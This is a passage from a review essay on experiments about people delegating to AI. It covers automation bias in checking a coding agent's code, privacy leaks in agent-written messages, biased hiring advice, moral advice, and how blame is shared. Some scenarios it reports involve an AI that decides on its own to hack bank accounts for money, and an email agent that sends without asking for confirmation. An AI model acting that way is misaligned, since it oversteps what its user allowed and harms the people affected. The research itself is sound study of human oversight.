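Planning ahead may affect how fairly people behave more than using a machine does. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe another study by de Melo in which people behaved more fairly through a machine than in person. People behaved as fairly as they did through the machine when they listed their moves for every possible situation before the game, with no mention of programming. This fits Rees's distinction between the "should self" that plans and the "want self" that acts.

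But the people who wrote rules for the die-roll program were also planning, and they cheated more than those who reported roll by roll. Planning probably helps most when something provokes people, such as another driver pushing in or a group member who stops paying, and a die roll doesn't provoke anyone.

The games also differ in whether good behaviour pays. In the six-player game, a group in which everyone contributes 20 units reaches the target, and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player has a 90 per cent risk of losing all 40 units, and so keeps 4 on average. Cooperation is worth five times as much, so a program that sticks to it is useful even to a selfish player. When the risk is 50 per cent, as it was for Terrucha's groups, players keep 20 on average whether everyone cooperates or nobody contributes. In the die-roll task, honesty always cost money, up to 25 cents.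 The machine may simply help people stick to whatever plan suits them.

Other research that Fernández Domingos and colleagues review fits this idea. People who design programs to trade or negotiate tend to make them act more selfishly than people do when they deal directly. Delegating to other people left recipients worse off in Hamman's experiments, but it can raise contributions when a group has to reach a shared target. Planning explains the self-driving car result better than this idea does, because cooperating there meant giving up a personal gain.

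In the experiments that found more cooperation, participants chose specific moves or picked a program that would make them. None of these experiments used anything like the dial, so their results don't contradict the finding about vague goals. The results are still good evidence against the claim that acting through a machine generally makes people behave worse. The experiments also measured something less clearly wrong than lying, since a player who holds back money in a game hasn't deceived anyone.

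The die-roll experiments lack the comparison that de Melo's team made. Researchers could ask people to write down in advance what they themselves will report for each face of the die, and then require them to follow that plan. If about a quarter of these people planned to cheat, as the rule writers did, the rule writers' extra dishonesty would have come from deciding in advance, not from delegating to a machine.

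## Experiments on what people notice in AI advice and AI-made work

A manager who gives an AI assistant a vague goal may still have to approve the pages it produces, or may ask it whether they are fair. Experiments on reviewing AI-made work and taking AI advice come closer than the die-roll experiments to measuring moral awareness. Many concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

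### Checking a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills build six small features with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault in two, and had a hidden fault in two. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in each feature. Code with an obvious fault failed these checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Code with a hidden fault passed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

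Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They dealt with the obvious faults readily, but they had little choice, because they couldn't move on until the checks passed.

Participants rarely missed a fault because they had done no checking. In one task, the agent's code added up members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced a total other than zero. Most participants did some extra checking, but often not of this kind.

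| How the checking went | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Recognised the fault through a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
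| Fixed the fault in some other way | 2 |

Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the faults in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their results. The rate also varied widely between faults. Nine of 12 people caught the missing refunds, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent's code merged classes that ran back to back.

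An obvious failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, a run of harmless changes would dull a manager's attention.

Some of the participants who checked little did so deliberately. One said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't deserve much effort. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person called careless acceptance "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, while another said they might not notice themselves doing it when busy. These people described saving effort, which differs from strategic ignorance because they had no wrongdoing to avoid learning about.

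Nobody in the experiment reviewed their own code or a human colleague's. People miss faults in such code too, so the 39 per cent figure does not measure how many more faults people miss when they delegate to an AI.

### From technical faults to ethical ones

The planted faults were technical. One would have overcharged people who were owed refunds, but participants had to judge whether the code met its requirements, not whether it treated anyone badly.

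Like the hidden faults, ethical flaws rarely cause a test to fail. Every button on the manager's cancellation pages works and the figure she cares about improves, so the pages look successful by all the usual measures. The assistant may not warn of the problem either. In the shoe-shop study by Krauß and colleagues, ChatGPT gave a single disclaimer.

Ethical flaws should be harder to catch in one respect. Dissanayake's participants had a written list of requirements they could reopen at any time, and each hidden fault broke one of them. The manager's instruction includes no requirement that customers be able to leave easily, so she has to think of it herself before she can check whether the work meets it. Moral awareness consists mostly of thinking of such requirements.

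On the other hand, she doesn't need to read code. Anyone who clicks through four screens of offers can see what they are for, and an invented customer review is obvious to someone who knows the shop has no customers yet. The programmers' confidence and their habit of checking in a general way probably carry over to ethical flaws, but the 39 per cent figure doesn't, because it varied so much even between six programming tasks.

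When researchers plant an ethical flaw in an experiment, it is hard to show that participants who let it through missed it, because they may simply disagree that it is a flaw. The same difficulty arises in human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers have to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate results. A system's supplier can say how accurate it should be, but it is unclear whether an employer's overseer has to accept the supplier's idea of fair hiring. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that the system has misled an overseer.

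### Private details in an agent's draft

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, largely avoided this difficulty by using each participant's own standard. They studied AI agents that look through a user's messages, notes and calendar and then write on the user's behalf. Each of 300 Americans imagined one of six situations, such as helping a friend with a job application or, as a therapist, posting on Facebook about recovery treatment. Participants first wrote their own message, then read one written by an agent, which always included details that most people would consider private, such as another applicant's traumatic experience or a patient's progress.

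Participants chose the message they preferred, or said that both looked good, and explained why. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had finished explaining. They then listed the private details in the agent's message and asked how harmful it would be to share each one.

People disclosed, on average, 15.7 per cent of the details that they later rated as harmful to share when they wrote their own messages. The messages they preferred contained 38.4 per cent of those details, or 55.0 per cent if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's message. Zhang and colleagues sorted all but four of the participants into six groups.

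| Message they accepted | Main reasons they gave | After the researchers listed the private details | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Privacy | Saw harm in sharing some | 85 (28.3%) |
| Their own | Sounding like themselves | Saw harm in sharing some | 38 (12.7%) |
| Their own | Sounding like themselves | Saw no harm | 22 (7.3%) |
| The agent's, or both | Usefulness and detail | Saw harm in sharing some | 64 (21.3%) |
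| The agent's, or both | Usefulness and detail | Saw no harm | 58 (19.3%) |
| Varied | Varied, and only two people mentioned privacy | Saw harm, but had shared the same details in their own message | 29 (9.7%) |

Only the first group clearly noticed the problem and acted on it. The second group also rejected the agent's message, but because it didn't sound like them. Judged only by their choices, they would have seemed to oversee the agent well. If agents learn to imitate a user's style, people may stop rejecting such messages for this reason.

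The fourth group provides some of the most direct evidence that delegation can hide an ethical problem. Of these 64 people, 50 left everything they would later call harmful to share out of their own messages, then accepted a message from the agent that included all of it. They seem to have missed the problem rather than noticed it and deferred to the agent, because they said they chose the message for its usefulness and objected to the details only after the researchers listed them.

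People can leave private details out of a message without noticing that they should. Someone who tells her mother that work is "busy but good" may just be keeping the message short, not thinking about her employer's secrets. When people write for themselves, brevity can protect others by accident. An agent that fills in the details removes this protection, and the user then has to notice a problem she had never needed to consider. The researchers' question may also have exaggerated the harm people saw, since heading a list of private details "how harmful?" suggests that sharing them is harmful.

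The two groups who saw no harm even after reading the list knew the facts, so they differed from the others in judgement rather than awareness. Participants on average also saw little or no harm in the therapist's post and in a book editor's post that gave away publishing news, but they rated leaks of their own personal details as more harmful. This is an ethical concern because people who can't review the message themselves most need the user's attention. However, two of the six situations put only the user's own privacy at risk, so the overall figures mix ethical awareness with self-protection.

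Nearly two thirds of participants said they would want to review an agent's message before it went out, but fewer than a third noticed the private details when they reviewed one. Participants couldn't delete a sentence, as real users can. They also wrote their own version first, which real users don't usually do, and Zhang and colleagues think this may have made them more alert.

The agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may reveal less. The experiment can't show whether people trusted the machine in particular or would have accepted any well-written draft, because it had no comparison group that believed a human assistant wrote the same message.

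### Biased recommendations in hiring

Some ethical flaws don't appear in any single piece of work. Researchers have found racial bias in the recommendations of AI hiring tools. They know less about how such recommendations influence the people who make the decision, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this influence with 528 people in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025).

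In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally well qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Names and membership of student groups indicated race. Participants chose once without help and three times with recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers controlled which race the recommendations favoured. They told participants the study was about efficiency and whether AI and people make similar choices.

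Participants had to pick three people, so they nearly always chose two of one race and one of the other. The results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, were as follows.

| Recommendations | Chance that a participant picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Usually white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
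| Usually non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

People followed the AI's recommendations almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and nearly as closely when it was extreme. Results for low-paid jobs were similar. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions. Those who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs and only non-white candidates for low-paid ones, a pattern that matches common stereotypes. When the AI did the reverse, their choices shifted by 49 percentage points on average.

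Participants had very little evidence of discrimination to notice, so this result doesn't show that the AI blinded them to it. Suppose a fair tool picks two candidates at random from four who are equally qualified, two of each race. Two of the six possible pairs are of a single race, so a third of the tool's recommendations will look completely one-sided. Each participant saw the extreme bias in just one round, so nobody could have recognised it, however alert they were.

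Each choice was also defensible. The four candidates were equally good, time was short, and using the recommendation to break a tie did not harm the employer. The discrimination exists only across many decisions, so a real recruiter who likewise sees two sensible suggestions at a time would lack the information to notice it, as the shopkeeper with the pricing algorithm does.

Some participants may nevertheless have noticed that the recommendations favoured one race and gone along with them. The 49-point shift could have come from people who saw the AI favouring minority candidates for good jobs and either approved or didn't want to seem prejudiced by disagreeing. Wilson and colleagues describe survey questions about the recommendations' quality and importance, but none about whether participants had noticed bias. To find out, researchers could show people the tool's last hundred recommendations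 and ask them, without mentioning race, to describe how it chooses.

Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing were about 13 per cent more likely to go against racial stereotypes. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. A test about race also reveals to participants what the researchers are interested in.

### Advice on a moral dilemma

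In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used two dilemmas about whether to kill one person to save five, in which the ethical question is obvious. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it was right to sacrifice one life for five. It generated arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others.

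They then showed 1,851 Americans one of these answers before asking for their own judgement. Some participants knew it came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a human moral adviser. The advice swayed people in both dilemmas, whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human. In the bridge dilemma, most participants approved of pushing the stranger if the advice favoured it, and most disapproved if the advice opposed it.

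When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80 per cent said yes. That alone doesn't prove that they underestimated its influence. In the bridge dilemma, 63 per cent approved of pushing after ChatGPT advised it and 25 per cent after ChatGPT advised against it. If the two groups were the same size, the advice could have produced the whole difference by changing the minds of 19 per cent of participants, which is close to the 20 per cent who said they would have judged differently without it.

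The better evidence comes from the judgements participants said they would have made without the advice. If they had correctly discounted the advice, these imagined judgements should have been the same whichever advice they received. They still differed depending on the advice, in most cases by as much as the actual judgements did. Participants also thought other people were more easily influenced, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

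The size of the influence is less certain. The researchers analysed only the 767 people, 41 per cent of the total, who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this restriction in advance, and it makes sense if the aim is to study people who took in the advice. But people who remember advice probably paid more attention to it, so the effect on ordinary users may be smaller.

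*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a later experiment with 1,269 people. The researchers used only the bridge dilemma and removed the reasons from half of the answers.

| Source of the advice | Reasons included | Approved of pushing after advice in favour | Approved of pushing after advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
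| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

None of the differences between advice with and without reasons was statistically significant, although people found advice more plausible when it came with reasons.

Neither experiment had a control group without advice. Other research has found that most people disapprove of pushing the stranger, so the advice in favour probably changed more minds than the advice against.

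Krügel and colleagues argue that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma and that people look for a justification afterwards. Participants who had followed the advice rated the same text as more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it, although they gave ChatGPT less moral authority than a human adviser. The researchers suggest that these participants rated the text more highly to make up for ChatGPT's lack of authority. A simpler possible explanation is that people expect less of a chatbot and are more easily impressed by it. Participants may also have had no firm opinion about the trolley dilemma, in which case any suggestion would have swayed them, and their answers had no real consequences.

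In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) reports a finding that fits the idea of an easy way out. Across two studies with 1,925 people, those who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced by advice from both experts and ChatGPT, regardless of how much they trusted AI. Decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant to this influence, so a manager who feels disgusted by the four screens may be harder to persuade than one who is merely unsure about them.

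The people in these experiments saw the ethical problem but deferred, at least in part, to the AI's advice. They did not recognise how much their answers depended on it. A manager who asks her assistant whether the cancellation pages are fair has already recognised that fairness is at issue, but she may mistake its answer for her own opinion and so have no reason to think about the question again.

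### Advice to lie

Advice can also push people towards something they know is dishonest. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported was worth 50 pence, and one in ten participants would be paid. Before reporting, most participants read short advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Other people had written some of the advice, and the language model GPT-J had generated the rest from similar examples.

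Honest reports should average 3.5. The experimenters couldn't see the dice, so they could measure lying only across a whole group.

| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 |
| Human advice to be honest | 3.92 |
| AI advice to be dishonest | 4.59 |
| Human advice to be dishonest | 4.58 |

Advice to be dishonest raised the average report by about 0.6 points, or 30 pence, whether a person or an AI had written it. Advice to be honest made no significant difference.

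Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice didn't reduce its effect. The average report after such advice was 4.61 when participants knew the source and 4.59 when they didn't. This is a weaker test of disclosure than it sounds, because the researchers had told the second group that there was an even chance of an AI author. But those participants couldn't tell who had written their advice. When asked to guess, 401 out of 803 were right, about as many as expected by chance.

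A label showing who wrote the advice might fail because people learn nothing from it about the die roll or about whether it is wrong to lie for money. Both were already clear to anyone who had understood the instructions. The label might make people trust the advice less as information, but they didn't need information. Leib and colleagues think people used the advice to justify lying.

The participants' ratings fit that explanation. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had read dishonest advice rated inflating a report at 41 for justifiability and 34 for appropriateness, compared with 28 and 26 among those who had read honest advice. So even people who had just read an argument for lying put it, on average, on the disapproving side of the scale. They gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, and some may have been excusing what they had already done. Participants divided responsibility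 between themselves and their adviser in much the same way whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

Advice to be honest didn't lower people's reports, which is further evidence that they hadn't overlooked the problem. Participants without advice already reported about half a point too much, so their reports could have fallen. If they had inflated them because they weren't thinking about honesty, a paragraph about honesty should have brought the average down. Zhang's participants, by contrast, raised more objections to the agent's message once somebody had pointed out what was in it.

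## Experiments on responsibility, guilt and blame when a machine is involved

People may let a problem pass because they think somebody else is responsible for it. Felt responsibility is how responsible people think they are for an outcome, and attributed responsibility is how responsible others think they are. The two can differ, since the manager might feel bad about her cancellation pages while her customers blame the software. Neither directly measures whether she noticed an ethical problem.

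### Overseeing a drone with fewer choices

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short flights, something went wrong, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so everyone had a failure to think about when they filled in the questionnaire.

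Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions, so it depended on having any choice at all.

The lower ratings from people with one action look like a fair description of how little control they had, rather than an excuse. In the first nine flights the AI always left the correct action available, so these people chose correctly more often than the others without having to work it out. They could reject the action, but that couldn't save the drone, and participants overall rejected every available action in under 2 per cent of decisions.

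An agent that presents one finished set of cancellation pages with an "approve" button puts the manager in a similar position, except that she can send the pages back. A second design might make her feel more responsible. But if both designs trap customers, her choice is only apparent, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such choices.

Users seem to want to approve an AI agent's actions before it takes them. In *Assistant or Actor* (2026), 20 students tried a real AI agent, and all 20 said the riskiest part of the email task was that the agent didn't ask for confirmation. One student admitted starting the send but still expected the agent to stop before sending. The drone experiment suggests that a confirmation button won't make people feel responsible if they have nothing else to choose.

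### Sharing a decision with a computer

The drone experiment can't show whether the AI mattered, because no participant had a human in the AI's place. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, made that comparison with 399 people in Germany. They used the payoffs from Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, in which players choose between an equal split with a stranger and a selfish, unequal one. Some participants decided alone. Others decided with a second person, and the unequal split happened only if both chose it. The rest decided with a computer that chose the unequal split as often as people had in an earlier session.

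Before learning the result, the participants who made the decisions rated their responsibility and guilt from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Deciding alone, compared with sharing with a person | Sharing with a computer, compared with sharing with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome | 14.1 points higher | 2.4 points lower (not significant) |
| Responsibility for the stranger's payment | 5.5 points higher (not significant) | 3.1 points lower (not significant) |
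| Responsibility for the other decision-maker's payment | No other decision-maker | 18.7 points higher |
| Guilt if the unequal split happened | 5.0 points higher (not significant) | 0.9 points higher (not significant) |

Sharing a decision made people feel less responsible for the outcome, and it made little difference whether they shared it with a person or a computer. By subtraction, people who shared with the computer felt about 16 points less responsible than those who decided alone. The large difference in the third row arises because, in the computer version, a real person still received the second decision-maker's money but had no say, so participants were deciding for someone who depended on them.

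The experiment measured guilt less precisely. The true difference between sharing with a computer and sharing with a person could plausibly be anything from 10 points less guilt with the computer to 12 points more. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner and least common among people who decided alone, but these differences weren't significant either.

An earlier version of the study, which Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) presented at a conference, reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility". The journal article, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), reports no such effect. The two statements may refer to different comparisons, since the figures show that sharing the decision had a clear effect, while having a machine as the partner had almost none. The computer was very simple and participants knew how it chose, so an assistant that plans its own work might affect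 people differently.

Four studies in Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues' *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people took more responsibility when their partner was an AI. In the first, 302 people imagined processing bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system, then read that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminating against applicants. On a slider from 0 to 100, they took 47.8 points of responsibility with an AI partner and 40.8 with a colleague. In two later studies the difference was about 10 points. People also assigned 9 to 14 points more responsibility to another employee when that employee's partner was an AI.

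Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to act otherwise. In the study that tested this explanation, ratings of autonomy accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect.

The slider may explain why these results differ from Kirchkamp and Strobel's. Participants used it to divide responsibility between two partners, so anyone who thought a program couldn't bear much responsibility had to assign more to the human, even if they felt no worse. Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants rated their own responsibility separately. The loan scenarios also described nothing that the participant had done wrong, so there was little to excuse. Still, participants could easily have blamed the machine, and on average they didn't.

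### Guilt when the machine is on the other side

Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, studied people who gain from a billing error. In their first study, 128 people imagined getting a restaurant bill with a mistake in their favour from either a waitress or an AI system. In the second, 303 people imagined leaving a shop and then finding that it had charged them $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. All ratings below are out of 7.

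| Who made out the bill | Intention to act honestly | Guilt about staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant: waitress | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| Restaurant: AI system | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| Shop: human cashier | 5.60 | 5.52 |
| Shop: AI checkout | 5.03 | 5.10 |
| Shop: self-checkout machine | 4.48 | 4.83 |

People expected to feel less guilty about staying silent when a machine had made the mistake, and they were less inclined to report it. Expected guilt did not differ significantly between the AI checkout and the self-checkout machine. In a third study, people who saw AI as more humanlike were more willing to report the error, but this accounted for only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The guilt scale in the restaurant study also asked whether people would feel "accountable" and "irresponsible", so it measured felt responsibility as well as guilt.

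These studies are weak evidence about delegation because the customers in them dealt with an AI, whereas the manager's assistant works for her. Her customers are human, and she might feel as guilty about trapping them as she would without an assistant.

Guilt may not be the main explanation. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) used a similar situation, in which a customer service agent mistakenly gives a laptop buyer an extra £200 off. In a study of 128 people, those who imagined dealing with an AI agent were more inclined to keep the money than those who imagined a human employee (5.41 compared with 4.74 out of 7). They also felt less judged, which statistically accounted for the difference. The abstract rules out guilt as the explanation, but the paper's studies report no measure of it.

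In a later study, Espartel and colleagues asked some people to write about a time they had worried about being judged, but this did not make them feel more judged by the AI agent. When participants chose there and then between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, the type of agent made no significant difference.

When people delegate work to an AI, feeling less judged might matter more than feeling less guilty towards the machine. A manager who asks a colleague to make cancelling harder risks the colleague thinking less of her, but she may not expect an AI assistant to judge her. Nobody in these studies gave the AI instructions, so this is a guess.

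### How other people punish and blame

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people are more lenient toward someone who delegates to a machine. In the experiment, 149 people solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. One answer, picked at random, determined whether a third person received extra money. For each possible case, the third person decided in advance whether to add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away.

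| Result and whose answer counted | Average reward, human delegate available | Average reward, algorithm available |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, decision-maker's own | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| Wrong answer, delegate's | €0.83 | €1.30 |
| Right answer, decision-maker's own | €2.03 | €2.38 |
| Right answer, delegate's | €2.09 | €2.70 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm received 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves, a significant difference (p = 0.041). People who had delegated to another person received only 10 cents more, which was not significant. There were no significant differences after right answers. The "punishments" were, on average, small rewards.

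This is weaker evidence for a special leniency towards machine users than it seems. The algorithm had a significant effect and the human delegate didn't, but Feier and colleagues did not test the difference between the two effects. That difference is about 35 cents, with a p-value of about 0.2 by a rough calculation from the published p-values. The experiment also concerned honest mistakes at a puzzle, so it provides little evidence about how people judge someone who gains from a machine's wrongdoing.

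Participants don't seem to have delegated to avoid punishment. Of those who could delegate to an algorithm, 56 per cent did, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a human, but the difference was not significant. Participants mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly themselves, which benefited the third person.

In Leib, Köbis and Soraperra's *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), decision-makers could take 100 points and leave a climate charity nothing, or take 60 and give it 40. Before choosing, some read advice favouring one option, written by a person or an AI. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged the decision-makers and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish them. Each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

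| Advice the selfish decision-maker had read | Points spent, human adviser | Points spent, AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

With no advice, evaluators spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about one point, worth about 13 pence, whether it came from a human or an AI. Evaluators punished selfish choices slightly more when the decision-maker had ignored generous advice. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 37.8 per cent of the responsibility to a human adviser and 35.7 per cent to an AI, with the rest going to the decision-maker. They therefore held people who had followed the AI slightly more responsible, but this did not change how much they spent on punishing them.

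How the user instructs the AI seems to matter much more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to separately rate the user's and the AI's blame, each from 0 to 100, in a story about an AI that steals money by hacking bank accounts.

| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
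|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Did neither, and the AI chose the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

A user who set only the goal received 37 points less blame than one who specified the crime, and about as much as one who hadn't set the goal. This is the clearest evidence that vague instructions protect people from blame for what a machine does. However, the users differed in their intentions as well as their instructions. Someone who asks for money hasn't necessarily wanted a theft, and participants thought the theft was much harder to foresee from the vague request (42 compared with 81 out of 100). The manager might get less benefit from vagueness, because making it hard to cancel is a fairly predictable way to reduce cancellations.

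Carro and Lagnado also described the AI to another group as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had set only the goal fell from 50 to 28. The user had done the same thing in both versions, so this looks like diffusion of responsibility. It also suggests that people will blame a user less when the agent appears to have more parts.

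### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap. A person is normally responsible for what she can foresee and control. If a machine changes through learning, its makers and users may be unable to foresee or control what it does, and the machine itself can't be responsible for anything. It then seems that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms.

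This is a claim about who deserves blame, so surveys can't prove it right or wrong, but they can show whether people behave as if there were a gap, and mostly people don't. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI, and when the story included a careless developer, they held the developer responsible too. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people strongly perceived AI assistants as tools but still saw them as sharing responsibility with their users. Assistants that took an active part received more credit than blame.

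Blaming a program has little practical effect, since nobody can fine it or send it to prison. John Danaher, another philosopher, says this creates a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but have no suitable target. They may then punish the wrong one. Feier and colleagues give the example of Arizona, where a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Some residents later attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

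*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asks mock jurors to divide fault for a harm, first with the AI system as one of the parties and then without it. In the paper, "blame leakage" means that some of the AI's share goes to someone other than the company that deployed it. In court, blame that goes to the user may mean she has to pay, and blame that goes to the victim reduces the victim's compensation.

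Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, describes how a human operator with little control over such a system can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's decisions a day could be in this position if one of those decisions harms someone.

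A responsibility gap can lead to a crumple zone, because when nobody clearly deserves the blame, it may fall on whoever is nearest. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people shifted responsibility onto a loan officer who worked in a team with an AI, even when nothing in the story showed that she had caused the harm. Carro and Lagnado found less blame for users who had only set a goal. The loan officer's job was to make the decision together with the AI, which may be why people expected more of her.

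The drone overseers with one available action felt less responsible, but nobody asked whether others would have blamed them less. A direct test of the crumple zone would ask outsiders to judge people in that position. If outsiders blamed them as much as they blamed overseers with six actions, the overseers with one action would be crumple zones in Elish's sense.

### Does feeling less responsible mean noticing less?

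People who feel less responsible when they use an AI could well notice fewer ethical problems too, although one doesn't necessarily follow from the other. A manager who thinks the legal department answers for the cancellation pages has less reason to open them. In Dissanayake's coding experiment, some participants said they had checked little because the stakes felt low. This suggests that people look less closely when they think a problem wouldn't matter much, but it doesn't show that feeling less responsible has the same effect.

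The drone experiment offers the best support among the studies of responsibility, because people with only one available action felt both less responsible and less informed. They also decided faster. However, the question about knowledge didn't concern an ethical problem, and a choice with one option takes less time. Feeling less informed may also have made participants feel less responsible, rather than the reverse. Philosophers usually say that people are responsible for a harm only if they helped cause it and understood enough about what they were doing, and participants may have reasoned the same way.

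The studies of billing errors show that guilt can fall while awareness stays the same. Giroux's participants all read that there had been a mistake in their favour, and the laptop story added that it "clearly benefits you financially and disadvantages the retailer". Those who imagined dealing with a machine had the same facts as everyone else but expected to feel less guilty or less judged. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's game, too, participants knew what the stranger would lose, and sharing the decision made them feel 14 points less responsible. The experiment in which people involved ChatGPT in dividing $10 followed the same pattern.

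People can also accept responsibility without raising an ethical concern. In the shoe-shop study by Krauß and colleagues, most participants held the person who wrote the prompts responsible for the page, but few voiced a moral concern. A high responsibility rating is therefore poor evidence that someone has noticed an ethical problem.

Part of the confusion is that "responsible" can mean having a duty before the work is finished or being to blame afterwards. Thinking "it's my job to check these pages" could make the manager look harder, but she can only think "it's my fault that customers are stuck" once she has learned of the harm. The questionnaires in these experiments mostly measure blame, while the argument that people will notice less depends on their sense of duty.

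Leib and colleagues describe a model of moral courage in which a person must first detect that someone is breaking a norm, then feel responsible and able to act, and then decide whether acting is worth the cost. A person who feels no responsibility can therefore notice the problem and still not act, which fits moral disengagement better than ethical fading. But the model describes a bystander who has already come across the wrongdoing, and the manager may never come across it if she doesn't think checking is her job.

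A low responsibility rating after the event is therefore hard to interpret. One manager might say she isn't responsible because she didn't know what the assistant had built. Another might have known and say the same thing as an excuse. A third might have noticed nothing at the time, but feel very guilty once somebody shows her the screens.

### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether feeling responsible affects whether people notice ethical problems, researchers need to vary that feeling before people review the work. They could give reviewers the same cancellation pages, which contain a trap, and randomly tell half that they will answer for complaints and half that another department will. Within each half, some would believe that a colleague made the pages and others that an AI assistant did. A few people in every group should instead get pages with no trap, to measure how often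 reviewers report a problem that isn't there.

Half of the participants should have to click through every screen, while the rest could open as many as they liked. The software would record which screens each person opened. The first question should be "What would you change before these pages go live, and why?", with no mention of ethics. The researchers would ask directly about fairness only after that, and then about responsibility and guilt.

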